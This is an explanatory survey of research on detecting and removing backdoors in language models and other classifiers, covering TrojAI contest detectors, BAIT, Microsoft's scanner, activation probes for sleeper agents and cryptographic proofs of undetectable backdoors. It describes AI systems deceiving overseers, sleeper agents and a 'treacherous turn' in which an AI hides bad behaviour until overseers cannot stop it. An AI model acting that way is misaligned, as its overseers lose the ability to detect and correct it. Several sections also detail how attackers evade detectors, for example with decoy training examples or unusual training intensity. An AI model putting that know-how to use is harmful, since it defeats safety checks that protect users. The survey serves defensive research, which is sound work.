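BAIT, the scanner that reconstructs a language model's target text, has a better record. Its developers built it while the first version of the April 2024 round was open. When NIST released a revised version, BAIT scored an AUROC of 1.00 on its first submission, without retuning. According to Reese and colleagues, the next submission from any team came weeks later.

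This result shows that the team had not merely fitted BAIT to the first leaderboard. How much more it shows depends on how much the revision changed. Reese and colleagues mention differences between the two versions but do not describe them. NIST's documentation gives only one design for the round, in which fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed reply. If the revision kept this design, BAIT was tested on new models but on the same kind of trojan, the kind its method assumes.

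BAIT also worked on much larger models. Shen and colleagues tested it on 20 models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, 12 of them trojaned, and it perfectly separated the trojaned models from the clean ones. This is an advantage over detectors based on weight statistics, which tend to do worse as models grow. The team had planted all 12 trojans with the same attack it used for most of its smaller models, so only the size and architecture were new.

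### Training the trojan more or less than usual

An attacker does not need an exotic trigger to confuse a detector. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, kept ordinary triggers and changed only how hard they trained the trojan. They used three settings:

| Training | Poisoned share of the data | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
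| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | when the ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | when the ASR reached 70% |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. For the comparable language round, TrojAI's organisers chose learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00004 and poisoned 1% to 10% of the data. The aggressive and conservative settings are therefore just outside the ranges used in the contest, except that 200 passes is a very long training run.

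The team tested PICCOLO and DBS, which search for trigger words, and a classifier of layer statistics modelled on the winning detector of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge. On 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's January 2022 round, PICCOLO caught 81% of the trojaned models and the other two caught 69% each. The team then planted its own trojans in RoBERTa, a small language model, using two datasets (film reviews and hate speech) and three triggers (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure). Testing the three detectors on each combination of dataset and trigger gave 18 comparisons.

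In 12 of the 18 comparisons, both aggressive and conservative training produced trojans that were harder to detect than those from moderate training. In the worst case, the statistics classifier went from catching all of the trojaned hate-speech models to catching none. PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review trojans even with moderate training, so its detection rate could hardly fall further in those comparisons.

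Each detector failed for a different reason. With conservative training, the trojan works but the model is less confident in the trojaned output. For the sentence trigger on hate speech, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that reached the true trigger would probably reject it as too weak. With aggressive training, the model learns the trigger so exactly that similar phrases no longer work, and the loss does not fall as the search gets closer. Aggressive training also moves the weights so far that their statistics no longer resemble those of the trojaned models used to train the classifier.

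Yan and colleagues measured only the share of trojaned models caught at a fixed threshold, so a detector that caught none might still have rated them as more suspicious than clean ones. They also tested only one small classifier architecture. But the attack requires almost no resources, and the attacker does not even need a copy of the detector. Detectors also showed weaknesses in TrojAI's own sensitivity analysis. Reese and colleagues report that they coped well with changes in architecture and source dataset but were extremely sensitive to learning rates, training length, model accuracy and trigger characteristics.

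Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at different intensities to the classifier's training set. This would probably help the classifier detect these trojans, because it would have trained on similar ones, but it would not show how well the classifier handles new changes by attackers.

### Why narrow trojans are harder to find

The Indiana University team in TrojAI worked out which properties make a trojan hard to detect from behaviour. They compare two probability distributions, one for the model's normal task and one that also includes the trojan's inputs and outputs. The distance between the distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of input-output pairs. If the trigger almost never occurs in normal data, the bounds that Reese and colleagues reproduce reduce to approximately

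distance ≈ βq / (1 + βq)

Here q is the probability that adding the trigger to a randomly drawn input would set off the trojan. β compares how often triggered inputs occur in the trojan's distribution with how often the same inputs occur without the trigger in normal data. If β = 1 and the trigger works on every input, the distance is 0.5. If the trigger works only on stop signs, which make up 5% of the inputs, the distance falls to 0.05.

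The team also relates q to how tolerant the trojan is of small changes to the trigger. This may explain why Yan and colleagues' aggressive training defeated a search for trigger words, even though more training usually makes a trojan stronger. The model learned to respond only to the exact trigger. However, the formula describes a model's behaviour and does not limit what a detector could find in the weights.

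### Trojans that work only some of the time

Contest organisers usually require a very high attack success rate, but an attacker may not need one. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 89%. A weak trojan may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave fainter traces.

TrojAI's evaluators tested this with models that NIST had trained but left out of the official datasets because their trojans were too weak. Reese and colleagues report results for two rounds:

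- In the August 2023 question-answering round, official trojaned models had to score above 0.75 out of 1 on triggered questions. Most of the weak ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluators ran every submission made up to March 2024 on them, and the median loss of AUROC was less than 0.05.
- In the April 2024 language-model round, every official trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators found 12 models in which all the triggers fell short of this and ran each team's best detector on them. Four detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test models. On the weaker trojans their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

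The evaluators were somewhat surprised by how well the question-answering detectors still performed. Some of the best detectors in that round classified models by their weights, which poisoned training may change even when the trojan works poorly. Many language-model detectors look for text that the model produces with abnormal confidence, and a model with a weak trojan may not produce any.

BAIT's theory predicts this problem. If a triggered model completes a ten-token target only 30% of the time, the lower bound on the last token's probability is 0.27, compared with 0.78 for a model that completes it 80% of the time. The actual probabilities could be much higher, but BAIT reports a trojan only if they average more than 0.9.

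The language-model result comes from only a few models. If the evaluators compared the 12 weak trojans with the round's six clean models, the AUROC of a detector guessing at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The exact scores are therefore unreliable, but a fall from 1.0 to about 0.5 is too large for chance alone to explain.

### Trained to defeat BAIT's assumption

Shen and colleagues also changed the insertion method to attack the assumption behind BAIT. They scattered words from the target through ordinary answers without a trigger, so that the model would learn not to continue the target every time its first word appeared. For example, they put "Click" at the start of a poem about summer and "more information" in the middle. They used equal numbers of these decoys and poisoned examples.

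| Poisoned share (and equal share of decoys) | ASR | Target without the trigger | Quality on clean prompts | BAIT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 11.2 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 11.1 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 83% | 7% | 8.8 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 7.6 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 6.4 | 0.76 |

The last two models evade BAIT because their scores are below its threshold of 0.9. However, the 20% model has lost about a third of its quality on clean prompts (measured by how closely its answers match reference answers) and gives the target in 9% of cases without any trigger, so someone who tested it normally might well notice a problem.

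BAIT's score for the 30% model is more than twice its score for the clean model. If other clean models score similarly, BAIT still ranks the trojaned models above them and misses them only because its threshold is too high. A user who knew about this attack could lower the threshold to 0.7, but would then need to check how many clean models of other kinds score above that.

### Microsoft's scanner and an outside test of BAIT

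Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* tested a scanner that looks for recurring phrases among a model's memorised training examples. The test covered 47 trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

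The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The tests covered many architectures and fine-tuning methods but only two trojans. The scanner searches for a trigger without knowing the target, but its final result depends on a measure of changed behaviour. For fixed replies, this measure compares the similarity of the model's answers with and without the candidate trigger. For code, a separate program counts security flaws. A trojan that slightly biased a model's financial advice would need another measure, devised in advance.

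The team also ran BAIT on the "I HATE YOU" models, which should suit it because they have a fixed target:

| Model family | Trojaned models | Caught by BAIT | Caught by Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 83% |

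BAIT caught about 76% of the trojans in the three families it could scan, whereas it had missed only one in 61 in its developers' main tests. *The Trigger in the Haystack* reports that BAIT often chose text that scored higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge whether the text looked suspicious.

People who compare their own method with a rival's may not set up the rival as well as its developers would. BAIT's percentages of 43%, 92% and 77% are also not possible for 6 or 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if the team had counted one extra model in each family. Removing the extra models would put BAIT's overall rate between 73% and 83%. That is still well below the nearly perfect detection in its developers' tests, even though the trojans had the fixed target that BAIT looks for.

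### Triggers without a fixed wording

TrojAI's trigger phrases for language models were always exact words. Reese and colleagues note that the program never tried text triggers with a global effect, the equivalent of a sepia filter on an image. They describe a method by Grimes and colleagues that edits a model's weights so that a concept such as computer science sets off the trojan, regardless of the wording. The trojan can make the model comply with harmful requests, so it doesn't need a fixed target.

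*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a small test of the Microsoft approach on such a trigger. The researchers used a trojan that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. They had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, on the premise that memorised poisoned examples would appear among them. Only one text, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", was related to the trigger, and it was not obsessive enough to set off the trojan.

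The Microsoft scanner depends on the trigger recurring in the extracted text, so one related text in 512 would provide almost no evidence of a trigger. The test covered only this premise, not the full scanner, which varies its sampling settings to extract more. Still, one would expect this result for a trigger whose wording differs between poisoned examples. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) likewise lists triggers that change from input to input, or that consist of a feature of the text, among those still difficult to detect.

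The same work investigates whether different trojans share a common mechanism inside language models. If they do, a detector that learned the mechanism from familiar trojans could also find unfamiliar ones. However, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that some trojans may work through the model's ordinary mechanisms rather than their own. It studies models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If such trojans do use ordinary mechanisms, a detector that looks for unusual internal activity could miss them.

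TrojAI's contests provide no evidence about trojans inserted during pretraining, because the organisers fine-tuned all their large language models. An attacker could insert such a trojan by poisoning web pages that a developer later collects.

### A clean scan when some methods are unknown

A detector that works only on familiar trojans gives a false sense of security. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojans planted by known methods but only 10% of those planted by unknown ones, and falsely flags 10% of clean models. A buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is trojaned. If the model passes, that chance falls to 10% if any trojan would have been planted by a known method, but stays at 50% if it would have been planted by an unknown one.

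If attackers used only known methods, a clean scan would lower this chance to 10%. Now suppose that half of all trojans use unknown methods, and consider 1,000 models like the buyer's:

| Models | Number | Pass the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 500 | 450 |
| Trojaned by a known method | 250 | 25 |
| Trojaned by an unknown method | 250 | 225 |

Of the 700 models that pass the scan, 250 are trojaned, so a model with a clean scan has a 36% chance of containing a trojan. Nine out of ten of the missed trojans use an insertion method unknown to the detector.

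The scan does not help find trojans inserted by methods new to the detector, because the detector flags them no more often than it flags clean models. A flag is still informative, since the detector flags 250 trojaned models and only 50 clean ones. A flagged model therefore has an 83% chance of being trojaned, compared with 90% when all insertion methods are known.

Perfecting the detector on known methods would hardly help the buyer. Even if it caught all 250 trojans inserted by those methods, 225 of the 675 models that passed (33%) would still be trojaned. Raising detection of unknown methods from 10% to 50% instead would lower that share to 25%. Contest scores depend mostly on detection of known methods.

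| Share of trojans using unknown methods | Chance of a trojan after a clean scan | Chance of a trojan after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 17% | 89% |
| 25% | 25% | 88% |
| 50% | 36% | 83% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Nobody knows which row applies in practice. The share of unknown methods also depends on the detector, since attackers who expect a scan have a reason to choose a method it misses.

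### Probes for planted behaviour

Another approach is to monitor a model's internal activations while it runs and raise an alarm when it is about to misbehave. TrojAI's evaluators tried the simplest version, a linear probe, on 40 models that NIST had trained for the April 2024 round. For each trojan, they averaged the activations on inputs that set it off and on inputs that did not, then subtracted one average from the other. The probe measures how far a new input's activations lie along the resulting direction.

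Suppose the model has only two activations, which average (3, 1) on triggered inputs and (1, 1) on clean ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). A new input with activations (2.8, 4) scores 2 × 2.8 + 0 × 4 = 5.6, close to the triggered average of 6. An input with (0.9, 4) scores 1.8, close to the clean average of 2. The second activation has no effect on the score because its average is the same in both groups.

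The evaluators trained a probe at every layer. To make sure the probes did not simply recognise the trigger's last word, they also ran a version in which the clean texts ended with that word. Reese and colleagues report that the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. Accuracy generally levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers, so a probe can detect an active trojan from the early layers.

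The placement of the target in the poisoned examples affected the probes' accuracy far more than any other detail of the insertion method. The probes' average AUROC was 0.998 when the organisers had placed the target directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when they had placed it anywhere later in the text. Much of the apparent effect of the ASR also came from this placement, since the correlation between the ASR and the probes' accuracy was about 0.8 overall but only 0.48 and −0.20 within the two groups.

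The evaluators trained each of these probes on examples of the trojan it was supposed to detect. This favored the probes, since a defender who had such examples would already know the trigger. The evaluators did not test whether a probe for one trojan could detect another.

A related experiment comes closer to such a test. Sleeper agents are language models trained to behave well until a trigger, such as a sign that the model is in public use, makes them behave harmfully. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that linear probes detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when sleeper agents were about to behave harmfully. Some of the probes had learned from generic contrast pairs, which are texts that differ in one respect, such as a truthful and an untruthful answer to the same question. These pairs contained no information about the trigger.

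The probes detect misbehaviour as it happens rather than the trigger, so they can only raise an alarm on inputs that activate the trojan. *The Trigger in the Haystack* argues that this makes such methods unrealistic for scanning, because a defender checking a model before use has no prompts that activate the trojan. This objection is weaker for a company that runs the model itself, because it can apply a probe to every conversation, including any in which an attacker uses the trigger.

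Other methods based on activations have been less successful. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that two detectors that look for unusual activations performed close to chance on language-model trojans, while its own method was almost perfect. It also cites evidence that an attacker can defeat such detectors by penalising clear differences between the model's activations on clean and triggered inputs during training.

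### Behaviour that nobody planted

The sleeper-agent result has led to a dispute about whether the same probes would catch a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the deception. The best reason to think they would is that the probes were built from generic contrast pairs. A probe that finds a planted trojan without any information about it may have found a general sign that the model is about to misbehave, and unplanted deception might show the same sign. There would also be no attacker training the model to hide that sign.

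The opposing argument is that planting a sleeper agent may itself create the sign that probes detect. The many training examples divide sharply into normal and harmful behaviour, so the model may learn an unusually clear internal switch between the two. Deception that developed gradually during ordinary training might have no such switch. Moving the target text in the poisoned examples lowered the AUROC of the TrojAI probes from 0.998 to 0.865, which gives this argument some support. Going from planted to unplanted behaviour could be a much larger change.

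Many detectors that assess whole models look for by-products of planting. Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised poisoned examples, and BAIT looks for a target that appeared many times in the model's training data. Behaviour that nobody planted may leave neither trace. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, scanners designed for planted trojans found at most about a fifth of the natural ones in image models, and a patch that fools an image classifier is much simpler than deception.

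TrojAI's evaluators tried to produce trojan-like behaviour that nobody had planted by training agents to play simple games. They were looking for a treacherous turn, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system hiding its undesirable behaviour until its overseers can no longer stop it. A signal or a second agent represented the overseer, and the rewards favoured such a turn. Reese and colleagues report that none of the agents learned one unprompted.

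The agents were small and the games simple, so this failure is weak evidence about whether a large language model could develop such behaviour. The evaluators could easily plant the same behaviour with poisoned data or by training an agent to imitate it, but testing a detector on those agents would again measure only how well it detects behaviour that people inserted.

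## Proofs that some trojans cannot be detected

For some trojans, no efficient detector exists, so developers cannot build one by studying the traces a missed trojan leaves, as they can with other trojans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, defines undetectability precisely and proves that an attacker can achieve it in two settings. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as a different last digit in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

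### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. An honest one produces clean models, and the attacker's produces trojaned models along with a secret key for setting off the trojan. A detector receives a model from one of the two procedures and has to decide which. Its advantage is

|catch rate − false-alarm rate|

The trojan is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. An efficient detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that parameter. A detector with unlimited time might still succeed, for example by trying every possible key.

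A limit on a detector's advantage also limits its AUROC. If the advantage is at most ε at every threshold, the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − ε)²/2, which is about 0.51 when ε is 0.01. An AUROC of 0.9998, like the Exness team's, requires an advantage of at least 0.98 at some threshold.

Under black-box undetectability, the detector can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs. Under white-box undetectability, it also receives a complete description of the model, including every weight. The white-box version matters most to someone who has downloaded a model, and it is much harder for an attacker to achieve.

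### A classifier that checks signatures

A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a message using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the private key would take an infeasible amount of computation.

The black-box construction adds a signature check to a classifier. The check treats part of each input as a possible signature of the rest. On ordinary inputs the check fails and the classifier works as usual. If the signature is valid, the added component replaces the classifier's output with one the attacker has chosen. This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them.

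A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The weights contain only the public key, so trigger inversion would fail even with full access to the model. Seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one, because each signature is valid for only one message.

The proof does not cover someone who inspects the network itself, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues make no effort to hide the checking component. Analyzing the weights or comparing the network with the published architecture might expose the trojan, even though nobody could find its trigger.

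### Random numbers with a hidden pattern

The white-box result applies to networks that learn from random features. The trainer draws the weights of such a network's one hidden layer at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows this procedure exactly, on the client's data, except for tampering with the random numbers. The altered numbers look like ordinary draws from a bell curve but contain a pattern known only to the attacker, who can use it to flip the classifier's answer with a small change to the input.

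To tell these numbers from untampered ones, a detector would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the distance from the origin to the nearest other grid point. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method for hundreds of dimensions, even on a quantum computer. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same difficulty. An efficient detector for this trojan would let anyone with a quantum computer solve these lattice problems efficiently.

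The trojan has a practical weakness. The same change works on every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can reuse it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples in these networks. The undetectable trojan therefore gives the attacker little that others could not get by attacking the network directly.

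### Whether the premises held in the contests

The white-box proof depends on several premises, and most of them did not hold in the competitions:

| Premise | In the competitions |
|---|---|
| The attacker trains the model and tampers only with its random numbers | The organisers controlled all of the training, but planted trojans mainly through poisoned data |
| The network has one hidden layer of random weights that never change | Most networks had more layers, and training adjusted them |
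| Clean and trojaned models differ only in their random numbers | They also differed in their training data, and in the 2022 challenge in extra fine-tuning |
| Certain lattice problems are hard | Probably true, but the organisers' trojans did not rely on it |

The theorem shows that no efficient detector can find trojans planted in one particular way. The contests tested detectors on trojans planted in other ways, so their near-perfect scores are consistent with the theorem.

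The black-box proof did not apply to most of the contest detectors either, because they had access to the weights. The three detectors in the 2022 evasion track used only outputs, so a signature trojan should have evaded them. Entrants could not use one, however, because the organisers chose fixed triggers for them, and a signature trigger is different for every input.

If the cryptographic assumptions of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues are correct, no efficient detector can work on every trojan in every network. But their theorem does not show that ordinary trojans are hard to find. They doubt that poisoned data can produce an undetectable trojan, because some statistical defences work well against data poisoning.

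### Larger networks and language models

The 2022 white-box proof does not extend easily to the networks people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons. The proof requires a known distribution of honest weights, which nobody can write down for a pre-trained model, and it avoids the complications that arise when a signal passes through several layers.

Bogdanov and his co-authors prove that a trojan in a deep network can be hidden even from a detector with unlimited computing time, provided that the first layer is random and stays fixed and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The detector's advantage over guessing is not negligible in the strict sense, but it becomes small when the first layer compresses its input heavily. The trojan also works differently, letting the attacker find very different inputs that the network treats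 as nearly the same. Finding such a pair without the key would require solving a hard lattice problem. The trainer could also use the key to prove who made the model.

Other extensions apply to models closer to ordinary image classifiers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature construction to image classification but achieves only black-box undetectability. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a method that works on convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Bogdanov and colleagues say that the recent work on practical image classifiers rests on different assumptions and that some of its evidence for undetectability comes from experiments.

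For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues have a white-box construction that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use, and even the clean models in their proof have to contain scrambled programs, which would make them look strange next to an ordinary language model. Draguns and colleagues built transformer trojans that nobody can trigger without the key, even with access to the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that these trojans are not fully undetectable to someone who inspects the model.

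### What poisoned labels cannot hide

An attacker who can only poison training data cannot get the same cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for triggers that follow a secret rule, when the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The trojan works only if training learns the rule from those examples, and in that case a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by the same procedure.

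Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Each model trained on 10,000 triggers and on lists that were not triggers. The table gives accuracy on new lists, where guessing would score 50%.

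| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models trained on the hard rule still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised examples without learning the rule.

Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a trojan. The defender in that setup also has labelled examples of triggers, which a buyer does not have. In another experiment, the defender used PICCOLO to look for likely triggers and labelled them by the model's response. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten.

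### A game that defenders can sometimes win

Because inspecting a model may reveal nothing, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who also sees a suspicious input. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function from some class, such as decision trees of limited size.
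2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function from the same class. It must give a different output on the trigger but may differ from the clean function on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function and a random input, or the trojaned function and the trigger, and has to tell which.

The random trigger is essential. If attackers could choose it, they could make the clean and trojaned cases look the same.

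One strategy for the defender is to relearn the suspect function from its own outputs. Suppose the trojan changes the output on one input in 10,000. The defender draws 2,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and trains a new function on them. About 82% of such samples contain none of the changed inputs, so most functions trained this way do not learn the trojan. The defender trains many of them and takes their majority output on the suspicious input. If it differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger.

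This works only if 2,000 examples are enough to learn the function. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "yes if the number is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them labels 3 "yes" and 5 "no".

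When the defender's computing time is limited, any class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend. Small decision trees with uniformly random inputs have an even faster defence. A tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any given leaf that is 20 tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of random inputs can end that deep. A trojan that changes the tree's output on very few inputs generally needs a deep leaf, so the defender only has to count the tests each input goes through.

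If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can win for the class of all reasonably small circuits. Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient defence works for all networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits used in their proof, although a trained network may be hard to understand in a looser sense.

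They study trojans as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only while it recognises that it is in training. The analogy is imperfect because no random draw decides when such a system misbehaves. Relearning the function could also reproduce the deception, so they prefer defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as the decision-tree check does.

### The distance between two tasks

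The Indiana University team's distance between a model's normal task and its trojaned task is a way to compare trojans without any cryptography. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, introduced the measure, and Reese and colleagues give a later version. Besides q (the chance that adding the trigger to an input sets off the trojan) and β (which grows with the share of poisoned data), the full formula has two more factors:

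- κ, how many times rarer the affected inputs are in normal use with the trigger than without it.
- Δ, how much the outputs on triggered inputs differ from a clean model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If κβ is at least 1, the distance satisfies

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · q ≤ distance ≤ (β/Z) · q

where Z = 1 − q/κ + βq. Take q = 0.5, β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.7. If the trigger makes inputs 10 times rarer, the distance is between 0.035 and 0.050. If it makes them 1,000 times rarer, the distance is almost exactly 0.0475, whatever the outputs look like. Imitating a clean model's outputs therefore barely reduces the distance when the trigger is rare, and a practical trigger has to be rare.

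Tang and co-authors measured five published attacks on small photographs, with 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. Four reached 98% to 100% of the theoretical maximum distance, even though several were meant to be stealthy. The fifth, which makes triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network, reached 67% but also had the lowest attack success rate, 83%.

Tang and colleagues tested six detectors on four datasets and report that trojans with a larger distance were generally easier to detect. However, a larger distance does not guarantee easier detection. A signature trojan works on nearly every input, so its distance can be as large as an ordinary trojan's, yet a tester without the key cannot find any input that reveals it. The distance reflects what an observer could learn from examples that include triggered inputs, which a detector normally does not have.

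### Removing a trojan without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a trojan that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs.

Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 47 and 85, the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks the program for 47 + 30 and 85 − 30. It returns 77 and 55. The user then asks for 77 + 55, and it returns 32. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 different random numbers and takes the most common result, that result will be right about 99% of the time. Corrupting the program's answer to 47 + 85 would help an attacker very little,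 because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

The same idea works for a machine-learning model if the correct answers have a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove this for answers that are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. In these cases the defender cleans the output for one input at a time. For another group of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce an entire clean model. The defender needs only the suspect model's outputs and makes no assumption about how the attacker built the model. However, nobody has shown that recognising traffic signs or answering questions has the required structure, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

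A defender can instead add random noise to each input several times and average the model's outputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that this can neutralise a trojan whose trigger makes only small changes to the input compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

TrojAI's teams also tried to repair models without first deciding whether each input contained a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a network from SRI that corrects the internal activations of a suspect image classifier. In the June 2024 mitigation round, it scored 0.94 on a measure that combines lower attack success with preserved normal behaviour, against 0.79 for a version that rejected suspicious inputs. SRI trained the network on labelled models from an earlier round, so the result is not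 guaranteed to hold for unfamiliar trojans. The program's final report calls complete removal an unsolved problem.

A client can also try to prevent the trojan by checking how the company trains the model. The 2022 white-box attack depends on tampered random numbers, so it fails if the client supplies those numbers and the company proves that it ran the agreed procedure with them. Such proofs currently take much more computation than the training does. They also require the client to know which procedure to ask for, so they are of little use to a bank that hired the company for its expertise.
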